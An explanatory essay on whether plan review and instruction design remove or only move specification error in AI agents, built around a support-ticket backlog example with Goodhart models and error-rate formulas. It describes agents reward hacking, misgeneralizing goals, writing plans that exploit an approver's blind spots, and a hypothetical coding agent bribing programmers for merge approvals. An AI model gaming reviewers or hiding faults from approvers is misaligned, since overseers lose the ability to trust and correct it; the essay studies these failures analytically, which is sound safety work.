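# Whether plan review and instruction design remove specification error or only move it

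## What are specification error, instruction design and plan review?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps. In current products it is usually a large language model with access to tools, so it can read files, run commands, send messages and change records. People mostly tell an agent what they want in one of three ways. Developers can train the agent on a reward, a number that goes up when the agent does well. Users can write instructions, or they can make the agent write a plan and let it start work only once they have approved it.

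*Specification error* is a difference between what people want from an agent and what they specify through a reward, instruction or approval. *Instruction design* means writing and revising instructions to reduce that difference. In *plan review*, a person or a second model reads the agent's plan and approves, edits or rejects it before the agent carries it out.

People disagree about how much instruction design and plan review help. Some argue that they only move the error, because an agent that used to produce whatever scored well starts to produce whatever reads well (the relocation argument). Others argue that a readable check before the agent acts leaves fewer errors undetected, even if it misses some (the checkpoint argument).

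### A backlog of support tickets

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear a backlog of customer-support tickets. The managers want every customer's problem solved, or at least nobody left waiting. The developers first train the agent on a reward that counts closed tickets. Closing a ticket takes one command, while solving a problem may take an hour, so the agent scores best by closing everything. The managers notice this and add the written instruction "clear the backlog without closing unresolved cases". They also ask to see a plan before the agent starts. The agent proposes to archive all tickets that have been inactive for 14 days.

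The plan would drop customers who are still waiting for a reply, because a ticket also goes quiet when the customer wrote last and the company never answered. The longer the company has neglected such a ticket, the more certain the 14-day rule is to catch it. The plan still looks like ordinary housekeeping. It follows the letter of the instruction, since archiving a ticket doesn't close it, and many tickets that nobody has touched for two weeks probably need no further work.

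The *approver* is the human or model that gives the approval. An approver who sees only the words "archive tickets inactive for 14 days" has little chance of noticing the problem. This makes the problem a *hidden defect*, which is a fault in a plan that the approver does not notice, given what it sees. The same approver might well notice it if those words appeared next to a count of the tickets where the customer wrote last.

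### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

The usual vocabulary for this kind of gap comes from DeepMind's safety team. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a version credited to Ortega and others (2018). The *ideal specification* is what the designers have in mind (their "wishes"). The *design specification* is what they use to build the system (the "blueprint"), such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the objective that best describes what the system does (the "behaviour"). In the ticket example, the ideal specification is that nobody is left waiting, the first design specification is a count of closed tickets, and the revealed specification is to close every ticket.

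Specification error is the gap between the first two. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), also from DeepMind, calls this "misspecification" and includes the training environment and training algorithm in the specification, along with the reward. Instructions and approved plans fit the same scheme, since they also come between what a person wants and what the system does.

A system can also fail to do what its specification says, which is a different fault that better wording does not fix. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent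 moving at random, even though the reward had been correct throughout. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that happened to fit its training situations. A ticket agent could fail the same way if every ticket in its training data that had been quiet for a long time had already been solved.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which gap caused a failure. Shah and colleagues leave this question open for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, and it generalized from being informative on other requests. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like that one, in which case the feedback itself was wrong.

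*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning or execution before blaming the objective. Plan review cannot catch an execution failure such as a script bug that changes the approved plan's 14-day threshold to 4 days. The paper adds that a mismatch between the human objective and the written criterion is only a *possible* defect, because the system may never act in a situation where the two call for different actions. The 14-day rule, though badly worded, does no harm in a week when no customer is waiting.

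### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designers would not want, such as closing tickets without reading them. It requires no ill will, only a score that is easier to achieve than the thing it was supposed to track. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions agents that exploit bugs in their training simulator, and standard scores for machine translation and generated images that give degenerate results when developers optimize them directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that small misspecifications can produce unacceptable results even with one person whose preferences are fixed and well defined, if the system optimizes rigidly for the literal wording. Its follow-up, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global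 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still lists reward hacking and the search for loopholes in specifications among the research areas.

Reward hacking is one instance of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart pressure*, then, is selection for a high score on an imperfect measure, which favours cases where the measure is wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

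- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: hard selection pushes into a range where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure breaks the link, as when a model learns to write longer answers because good answers used to be long.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other goals exploits the measure, as in the (possibly untrue) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

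The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the one about answer length from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable. In their simplest model, the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected value of G for a given M is half of M. A plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 2 is worth 1. A positive score therefore overstates a plan's value on average, but the plan with the higher score is still the better choice.

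That mild result depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score among the top-scoring cases goes with a *worse* true value. For plan review, this suggests that a reviewer's many small misjudgements may matter less than a few enormous ones, if those are among the plans that look best.

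### How people state what they want

The reward is the hardest of the three channels for a user to inspect, because it is applied during training and the user sees only the resulting behaviour.

Instructions come later and in ordinary language. A user types a request or keeps a standing file such as CLAUDE.md, which the coding agent Claude Code reads as guidance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 14 accept written policies of some kind, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 16 let users set limits such as which folders the agent may touch. They argue that a request like "fix this bug" leaves most edge cases undecided, and that a natural-language policy works only as far as the model interprets and follows it, but software can check a folder limit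 mechanically. The managers' sentence about unresolved cases is a natural-language policy, so it depends on the agent understanding "closing" to include archiving, while removing the archive command would prevent archiving however the agent read the sentence.

Wang and colleagues describe how one request to restructure code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write or command, and users end up clicking through them without reading. Plan review gathers those decisions into a single document that someone can read before the work starts.

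For example, Anthropic's agent Claude Code has a documented "plan mode" that the user switches on with a keyboard shortcut or by typing /plan before a request. The agent then reads the project, runs commands to explore it and writes a plan. The software blocks edits until the user approves, except in a terminal session where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent work in "auto mode", approve it and check each edit by hand, or send the agent back with a note on what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite parts of it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement for that company's agent, which can also start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

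Auto mode adds another approver, a second model that reviews actions before they run and blocks, among other things, those that go beyond the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, so for many users a model now checks each action unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Auto mode would probably do little for the neglected customers, because archiving old tickets is within the request once a manager has approved a plan to do it.

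### Approval as a gate and approval as a reward

An approver's decision can serve two purposes. With *approval as a gate*, the decision determines only whether a plan runs and leaves the model unchanged. The approval step in Claude Code's plan mode is a gate that ends planning and changes what the agent may do for the rest of the session. With *approval as a reward*, developers use approvals to train the agent, which selects for behavior that obtains them. Designs for "approval-directed agents" go further and make the overseer's approval the whole objective.

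Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling, a detailed method for using approval as a reward. Users give feedback on what the agent does, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent then trains on the predictions. Leike and colleagues hoped this would deal with specification problems in general, because people can often recognize a good outcome that they could not define in advance. They acknowledged that this assumes a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough.

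Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which developers train a coding agent on programmers' comparisons of its code changes, and the agent learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to get those clicks is to write useful code, but the agent later finds that stealing money and bribing the programmers works better. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible as written, and they classify it as misgeneralization because the feedback was sound. If the programmers had been merging bad code because it looked good, the feedback would have been wrong, and the failure would have been specification error.

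A gate and a reward are less distinct than they seem from the definitions, because a gate also selects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator admits everything that scores above some threshold, as an approver roughly does, and that alone is enough for the regressional effect. If an agent redrafts after every rejection until a plan passes, the plan that runs may simply be the one whose fault was hardest to see. This pressure ends with the task, whereas training carries it into every later plan. If a company saved the gate's approval decisions and trained on them, those decisions would become a reward.

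### Moving error, removing it and adding to it

Whether plan review helps with the backlog depends on the results for customers. Suppose the approver spots the flaw and changes the rule so that the agent archives only tickets where the company wrote last. If the waiting customers then get answers and nobody else is worse off, the review has removed error.

Suppose instead that the agent's next plan is to send every old ticket a stock question ("Is this still a problem?") and archive the ones that get no reply within 14 days. The company will then have written last on every archived ticket, so the plan passes review. But many of the same people, tired of waiting, don't reply and drop out of the queue anyway. The error has moved, because the approver caught one fault and the new plan introduced another of about the same size that the same review misses.

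Review can also add error. An approver who misreads a sound plan may edit a fault into it. The managers may also stop checking a weekly sample of archived tickets because someone now reads the plans, and faults that the sample used to reveal then go through.

In most real cases, review will remove some errors and move others. How much error is left depends on the *catch rate*, the share of faulty plans that a review detects, and the *return rate*, the share of detected faults that come back in a form the same review misses. If every detected fault came back, review would only have moved the error, and if none did, each catch would be a real reduction. Faults differ in size, though, so counting them can mislead. A review that stops fifty needless reminder emails but misses one lost insurance claim has a high catch rate, even though the lost claim may be the only serious fault.

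## Why might plan review only move the error?

If every fault that an approver caught came back in a form the approver missed, plan review would only move the error. The relocation argument gives a reason to expect this, or something close to it. It has four premises:

1. The approver's judgement differs in some cases from what people want.
2. Something selects plans for approval.
3. That selection finds the cases where the judgement is wrong.
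4. The error that gets through is no smaller than the error before the review.

The first three premises explain how a fault ends up where the approver can't see it, but not how large it is. Suppose the 14-day rule from the ticket example would have dropped 200 waiting customers, and the agent's second plan, with its stock question, would drop 40. The first three premises all hold, since the approver has a blind spot, the agent redrafted until a plan passed, and the plan that passed has its fault in the blind spot. Yet 160 fewer customers lose their place in the queue. The conclusion that the review *only* moved the error therefore also needs the fourth premise, that the second number is at least as large as the first.

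### What the approver gets wrong

Hardly anyone disputes that approvers make mistakes. It still helps to know which mistakes, because some are easier to fix than others.

*Approval directed agents*, an article by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, proposes an agent called Arthur that depends completely on the judgement of a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice, so his imagined review can be far longer and more detailed than a real one. Arthur still inherits Hugh's mistakes. When it plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, and those may lose the game.

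The way Hugh gives ratings can also introduce an error. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action and a collapse is rated no lower than any other wrong choice. Christiano suggests that Hugh give a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a slightly lower rating for needless caution than for the best action. An approver who can only accept or reject plans has a similar problem, because the agent can't distinguish a rejection over a typo from a rejection over deleting a customer database. Adding a note on what to change would help.

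Approvers also see less than the planner does. If a plan calls for synthesizing a particular DNA sequence and releasing it into a pond, the system that wrote the plan presumably has information about what the sequence is for, but the approver sees only a string of letters.

Christiano answers part of this in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where he argues that an approver needs to know only what the agent knows, not how everything will turn out. Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the agent well, the approver only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. Similarly, in the backlog case, the managers don't have to predict how each customer will react to the 14-day rule, but they do need to know who wrote last, which the agent can look up in the ticket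 records.

That makes the approver's task smaller, but the task may still be too large. Christiano treats it as an open question whether people, with help from other AI systems, can understand everything that a capable agent "understands".

### What selects plans for approval

An approver with blind spots does limited harm if the plans it reads have nothing to do with those blind spots. It misses some faults and catches others, and the catch rate stays about the same from one month to the next. The relocation argument needs something that favours plans because the approver will accept them. There are four likely sources of such selection:

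- *Training on approvals*: developers adjust the model so that it writes more plans like the ones that approvers accepted.
- *Choosing the best of several drafts*: the agent, or the software around it, writes several plans and submits the one that looks most likely to pass.
- *Redrafting after rejection*: the agent changes a rejected plan and tries again. Each rejection also gives it information about what the approver checks.
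- *Keeping the agents that please*: users stay with products whose plans they like, and firms keep the model versions and prompts that get the most plans approved.

When approval is only a gate, training on approvals stops, but the other three can all continue. Choosing among drafts selects for approval only if somebody ranks the drafts by how likely they are to pass. A company could rank them by something else, such as how many waiting customers each plan affects, and the approver's blind spots would then not influence the choice.

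The pressure from redrafting can carry over to later tasks if the agent keeps notes. A note such as "the managers object to archiving" will then shape its next plan, even though nobody has retrained the model. Selection among products can create similar pressure, more slowly and crudely, without anyone intending it. For example, a company that has never trained a model may renew its contract with the vendor whose agent gets the fewest rejections.

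Even when the managers' decision is used as a gate, the agent may have learned what people tend to like before the managers review its first plan, if developers trained the underlying model on people's ratings of its answers. Calling the decision a gate describes only what happens to it after it is made.

The pressure from these sources depends partly on how many plans they search through. A wider search is more likely to find an unusually good plan, but also more likely to find one that fools the approver. Choosing among two or three drafts therefore seems fairly safe, unless past approvals shaped the model that writes them. In that case, most of the selection has happened before the approver sees any drafts.

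### Whether selection finds the mistakes

Approvers mostly prefer good plans to bad ones, so selecting for approval also selects for quality. Some faulty plans will still be approved by chance. The argument that review only moves the error is weak unless selecting for approval produces plans that the approver wrongly accepts more often than chance would.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that one type of agent would look for those mistakes. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an agent whose only goal is a high score on some evaluation, such as how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. According to Turner, this agent has an incentive to search for plans that the evaluator rates too highly, because its goal is the score rather than actual diamonds.

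He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. In the second case, the boy has a reason to study his mother's weak points, because convincing her that he is working serves his goal as well as working does. He might still do his homework if that is the easiest way to get a good evaluation.

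Turner thinks it is misleading to call an evaluation of diamonds a slightly inaccurate stand-in for diamonds. If two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, became vastly more intelligent, he expects both would produce diamonds. He expects that an agent that pursues *evaluations* of diamonds would produce none if it became vastly more intelligent. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

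Turner's argument covers too few cases to support the claim that plan review only moves the error. It applies to an agent whose final goal is high evaluations, and he stresses that rewarding an agent with evaluations during training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Training might instead produce one that does the work. He also exempts a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best, since that person is still trying to achieve something other than the feeling.

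Turner's example leaves out a common case, in which an agent at a gate needs approval to start but may have no interest in approval for its own sake. Such an agent gains nothing by misleading the managers if it shares their idea of a cleared backlog. If its idea differs, the managers could block its goal, and a plan that conceals the difference would help it. A gate can therefore give an agent a reason to exploit the approver's mistakes, but only if an earlier error has left the agent with a different goal from the approver's.

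The form of the plan also matters. Turner expected little trouble of this sort when an agent chooses from a short list of simple actions, but serious trouble once the options include something like a three-paragraph description in English, because there are so many ways to word a proposal. Most plans that people review today are at least that long. A template with fixed fields would leave fewer ways to mislead, but also less room to explain an unusual plan.

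### Putting the goal inside the agent

Turner proposes instead to build agents that have the intended goal directly, as the first boy does. If this worked, the agent would have no motive to fool anyone, and plan review would guard against honest mistakes.

Critics replied that developers would have to instil that goal somehow, probably by rewarding behaviour that looked right to them. If they accidentally reward a plan that produces convincing pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures. If they reward lines of thought about making pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may one day cover the planet in clear quartz. The boy's values might also turn out slightly wrong, so that he values difficult work for its own sake and keeps enrolling in harder courses while his grades fall. The relocation argument therefore applies to Turner's own proposal, since the evaluator's mistakes now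 enter during training and stay in the agent's goals.

Turner answered that slightly wrong values do much less damage than a slightly wrong evaluator. A student who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will probably both do well at school, and neither is looking for a way to fool himself. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds would avoid a line of thought it expected to end in self-deception, because self-deception produces no diamonds.

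The critics' best response was that the agent will avoid only what *it* considers a mistake. If its concept of a diamond includes quartz, it has no reason to correct the concept, and the developers end up with quartz. For them, this is hard to distinguish from what happens when an agent finds a loophole in their evaluation.

Critics also argued that an evaluator can have flaws, as long as the particular agent being evaluated can't find and use them. An evaluator who can inspect the reasoning behind a plan, or even the agent's training history, is harder to fool than one who reads only the finished plan. Turner pointed to more than ten years of failed attempts to build evaluators that can't be fooled. One critic wondered how much that proves, given how few researchers had tried.

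Turner's argument is strong against agents that pursue approval as their final goal. It is weaker as a general case against review, because his alternative also depends on people judging correctly at some point. The remaining dispute is largely over whether mistakes do more damage in the evaluator or in the agent's own goals, and pointing out that both contain mistakes doesn't settle it.

### Using the approver's present judgement

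Christiano anticipated that Arthur, an agent maximizing Hugh's approval, might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He suggested making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, rather than because it helps win a high rating at the end. Hugh would presumably not approve of a step like "look for something Hugh will misjudge", so Arthur wouldn't take it.

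One reader objected that internal approval only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level, because he can misjudge an internal step just as he can misjudge an action. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the options, although even a simple generator will find options he misjudges if the search runs long enough. So internal approval can help if the individual steps are easier to judge than the whole plan, but it may not help at all if a harmful plan consists of steps that each look harmless.

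A related idea is to have the approver judge a plan before it can affect them. An agent that maximizes a person's future rating has a reason to manipulate that person into giving a high one. But if the person rates the plan before any manipulation takes place, a plan to manipulate them should get a very low score. People were still interested in this idea in 2026, including some who expect Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents to fail.

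Human pride roughly illustrates how it might work. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, feels ashamed and drops the plan, even if he is sure he would get away with it.

We don't know whether anyone could build an AI that works like Alex. An AI may consider far more plans than people can read, so it would need a learned imitation of the person who approves them, and that imitation could differ from the real person. The imitation would also share the person's limits. Someone who knows nothing about plasma physics can't usefully judge a proposal in that field, and neither can an imitation of them. Alex's imagined Hugh could also be wrong, and if Alex never asks the real Hugh, nothing will correct the error.

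In ordinary plan review, the approver already decides before the agent acts, which is the main feature of this idea. That should stop a plan that openly proposes to mislead the approver later, but it does much less against a plan that is itself misleading, because the approver reads the plan while forming a judgement. Christiano mentions the extreme case, in which an agent chooses proposals so carefully that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgement. He notes that some safety researchers consider this a fatal problem for training on human approval.

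### Whether the error is as large as before

Christiano considered an objection very close to the relocation argument, that approval-direction hides the hard problems by pushing them into the definition of approval or the inner workings of the agent, where they are as serious as they would be for an agent with a fixed goal. In the Arbital text, he concedes part of this. He agrees that, for both kinds of agent, somebody still has to define "the user" and what it means to approve "upon reflection", and build a system that reliably finds actions the user would approve of.

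Christiano also thinks approval-direction avoids other problems. Designers who give an agent a fixed goal may have to commit in advance to a theory of good decisions and a precise account of what is valuable. An approval-directed agent can leave many such questions until they come up, and a person can then reject an answer that looks repugnant. If he is right, some problems stay the same size and others shrink, so the total would be smaller, contrary to the fourth premise.

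Mistakes about approval may also do less damage than mistakes about goals. Christiano imagines that Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates everything superficially. He argues that the agent, Arthur, would then do careless work but wouldn't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and that people would soon notice the problem. An agent with the wrong fixed goal would have a motive to hide the error. Some terrible proposals are also easy to reject. A user doesn't need special expertise to refuse when an agent proposes to take apart the user's brain to learn their preferences more accurately.

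This reassurance depends on the approver recognizing a bad proposal. A superficial approver might reject the brain plan but accept the 14-day rule, and a capable agent searching for high ratings could find something much worse than the 14-day rule that looks just as dull. Christiano's expectation of careless but harmless work fits an agent that makes no special effort to exploit Hugh, whereas Turner's argument is about an agent that tries to exploit him.

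Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that humans can check the plans that matter most. People would want a very capable system to produce plans they couldn't have come up with themselves, and they may also lack the knowledge to judge those plans. The faults that get through could then be few but enormous.

Judging a plan can still be easier than inventing it. In mathematics, people can often check a proof they could never have found. Long-term strategy is much harder to check, since a bad strategy may look sensible for years. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore seems most serious for plans whose results come late and can't be undone. It has little bearing on a support backlog, where someone with the ticket records can check in an afternoon who is still waiting.

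### When an imperfect measure makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth asks when pursuing an imperfect measure leads to bad results. He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the true value of a situation depends on several features, but the measure (the *proxy*) covers only some of them. Improving any feature uses up limited resources. In this model, an agent that maximizes the proxy reduces every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on those features could have gone to the ones the proxy covers.

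This supports the third premise, since the selection does find what the measure misses, but it doesn't yet show that people end up worse off. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two features, x and y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x, so maximizing it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. People who started at x = 3 and y = 3 had a value of 6 and lose about 1.75, while people who started at x = 2 and y = 2 had a value of 4 and gain about 0.25.

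Neth therefore distinguishes loss relative to the best achievable outcome, which is about 6.64 here, from loss relative to the starting point. Optimizing the proxy falls short of the best outcome from both starting points, but it leaves people worse off than before from only one of them. The fourth premise is about loss relative to the starting point, so evidence that approvers fall short of the best outcome doesn't establish it.

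Neth is still fairly pessimistic. He argues that pursuing a proxy will eventually make things worse than they were at the start if some neglected feature is in reasonable shape now and the loss from letting it fall to its minimum would outweigh any gains elsewhere. He finds these conditions plausible for many real measures. For example, a department that maximizes its number of publications may at first do more good research but later publish many versions of the same paper. But the result concerns the long run, and Neth notes that it doesn't show how quickly things go wrong. A manager therefore can't use it to predict the effect of three rounds of redrafting at a gate.

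A third feature brings his example closer to plan review. Let x be the number of tickets the agent clears, y the quality of its records, and z the help that waiting customers get. The true value is x + y + z, with 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20 and no feature below zero. The managers look at x and y but miss z.

| What the agent does | Tickets (x) | Records (y) | Help for waiting customers (z) | True value |
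|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the ticket count | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Maximizes the managers' approval (x + y) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| Works evenly, with nothing maximized | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.50 |
| Maximizes the true value | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

Suppose the company replaces a reward for closed tickets with a reward for the managers' approval. The managers have a blind spot, training selects for their approval, and the waiting customers get nothing, as the first three premises predict. The true value still rises from 4.17 to 6.50. The waiting customers also got nothing under the old reward, so the change did not make them worse off.

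Now suppose the company had an agent that worked fairly evenly and was under no particular pressure. If the company starts training that agent on the managers' approval, the true value falls from 7.50 to 6.50. The approvers and their blind spot are the same as before, but the company has added pressure, and the waiting customers lose the help they used to get.

The numbers are invented, and real approvers may also misjudge the things they do look at. But the example shows why the fourth premise can't be true or false of plan review in general. The premise is more plausible when approval adds selection pressure to an agent that was behaving reasonably than when it replaces a cruder target that the agent was already exploiting. Using approval only as a gate adds less pressure than training the agent on it, because the agent then needs only a plan that passes, not the plan that the managers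 would like most.

Hard limits can reduce the damage from what the approver misses. In Neth's two-feature example, the loss is limited because y can't fall below zero. If software guaranteed the waiting customers a minimum level of help, say z = 1, an agent that maximized the managers' approval would reach a true value of about 7.34 instead of 6.50. Removing the archive command is a limit of this kind, and it works even if no manager notices that archiving is a problem.

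Neth also discusses the simpler remedy of pursuing the proxy while things improve and stopping when they get worse. He considers this reasonable where people can tell whether things are improving. If the plan has a hidden defect, the approver can't tell that from the plan, so somebody has to check the results as well. For the backlog, that could mean phoning a few customers whose tickets the agent has archived.

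## How much error can review remove if agents adapt to the reviewer?

How much error a review removes depends mainly on its catch rate and the return rate. Small models of the ticket backlog show how these rates combine with a few other quantities. The models use invented numbers, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't estimate how well any company reviews plans.

### Redrafting after a rejection

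Suppose the agent writes 1,000 plans a year, each for a different backlog, and 200 of the first drafts are faulty. The managers catch 160 of these and approve the other 40. The agent redrafts the 160 until the managers approve them, so every backlog ends up with a plan that runs. If the agent repairs all 160, only 40 faulty plans run. If half of the 160 come back still faulty in a way the managers miss, 120 faulty plans run. If all of them do, the total is 200, the same as with no review.

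In general, let b be the share of first drafts that are faulty, c the catch rate and d the return rate. The share of plans that run with a fault is the share missed the first time plus the share caught and returned:

b(1 − c) + bcd = b[1 − c(1 − d)]

Review removes bc(1 − d) of error. With b = 20% and c = 80%, the remaining error is 4% at d = 0, 12% at d = 0.5 and 20% at d = 1, where review only moves the error.

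A review with a high catch rate therefore removes less error than it seems to. A review that catches 90% of the faults removes only 9 of the 20 percentage points if half of the caught faults return, while one that catches half of the faults removes 10 if none return.

In the model, all faults are equally serious, and the managers read a fifth draft as carefully as a first. The value of d is also fixed. That is doubtful if the agent keeps notes on past rejections, because the return rate may then be higher in December than in January. If the company abandons rejected plans altogether, no fault can return, but the backlogs those plans covered also stay uncleared.

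### Faults that return by chance

Some faults would get past review after a rejection even if the agent learned nothing from it. An agent that starts over from scratch will occasionally write another faulty plan, and the managers will occasionally miss the fault.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are correct when a system keeps trying until a check accepts its answer: pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). p is the share of attempts that are correct, T is the rate at which the check accepts correct ones, and F is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the backlogs, p = 0.8, T = 1 and F = 0.2, which gives 95.2%. So 4.8% of the plans that run are faulty, slightly more than the 4% that would remain if the agent repaired every fault the managers caught.

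The result is much worse if the faults are concentrated on hard backlogs. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 backlogs are easy and the agent gets 5% of them wrong, while 200 are hard and it gets 80% of those wrong. There are still 200 faulty first drafts, and the managers still catch 80% of the faulty drafts of each kind. But each fresh attempt on a hard backlog has a 20% chance of being sound and a 16% chance of being faulty but passing, so about 44% of the plans that pass for hard backlogs are faulty. Over the year, about 97 faulty plans run instead of 48. The return rate is 36%, even though the agent still has no information about the managers.

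*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming, using human-written unit tests as the check. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. When the researchers penalized code that passed the tests but contained subtle bugs, extra attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses.

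A high return rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has adapted to its reviewer. To test for adaptation, a company could tell the agent why its plan was rejected in a random half of cases, make it start afresh in the other half, and then check the plans that pass against the ticket records. If the plans written with reasons have more hidden defects, the agent is using the reasons to get past the managers, whereas fewer defects would mean it is using them to repair its plans.

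The check on those plans has to differ from the review they already passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of attempts are correct and a checker accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass the checker 75% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. After a single check, up to 56% of accepted answers are correct. If the same checker judges each answer many times and the majority decides, this falls to 50%, because the persuasive wrong answers pass every time.

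### Checks the agent has not seen

One way to lower the return rate is to withhold part of the test. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on an AI alignment forum, suggests describing a goal in more detail than the planner needs and giving it only part of the description. For instance, the planner is told to get hot coffee onto the user's desk within five minutes. The withheld conditions are that the building's water and energy use stays normal, nobody extra enters the house, and there are no loud noises. If the plan meets those conditions even though the planner wasn't aiming for them, it is probably a reasonable way to get coffee.

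The post warns that the hidden check stops working if someone reworks the goal every time a plan fails, until a plan passes. That would be like training a machine learning model on its validation set, the data developers set aside to test it. The post also predicts that a planner that knows about the hidden check will look for a way around it.

The ticket managers could withhold from the agent the condition that no archived ticket may end with a message from the customer. The 14-day rule would fail this condition, which would show the managers an important flaw in the rule. But if they then told the agent about the condition, the stock-question plan would satisfy it exactly, and they would need a new condition, such as a limit on how many customers leave without an answer.

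### Errors that review adds

The formula so far assumes that review never harms a sound plan. Let e be the share of sound first drafts that end up faulty because of the review. The total is then

b[1 − c(1 − d)] + (1 − b)e

Suppose 20% of plans are faulty before review (b), review catches 80% of the faults (c), half of the caught faults return (d = 0.5), and review spoils 5% of sound plans (e). Then 16% of the plans that run are faulty. If review spoils 10% of sound plans, the faulty share stays at 20%, and above that review does more harm than good. This threshold falls as more of the caught faults return. If nine in ten return, review does more harm than good once it spoils more than 2% of sound plans.

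Approvers can also reject a good plan because it isn't what they expected. A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* objected that a condition that only reflects what people expect a solution to look like will rule out good solutions nobody thought of. Another of the post's conditions, that the agent use the kitchen kettle, might be an example. The formula doesn't count the loss if the replacement plan is merely duller, nor does it count the extra time customers in a backlog wait with every redraft.

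A company that saves the first drafts can estimate e by taking a random sample of plans that changed during review and checking both versions against the records. Without the first drafts, it can't tell a fault that a manager introduced from one that the manager missed.

### Choosing the best-looking draft

The agent can write many drafts and let the approver pick the one that looks best, instead of redrafting after a rejection. Suppose the approver's score for each draft is its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draft's true value is then half its score on average, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model.

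| Drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Average true value | True value if the approver overrates 1 draft in 1,000 by a further 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

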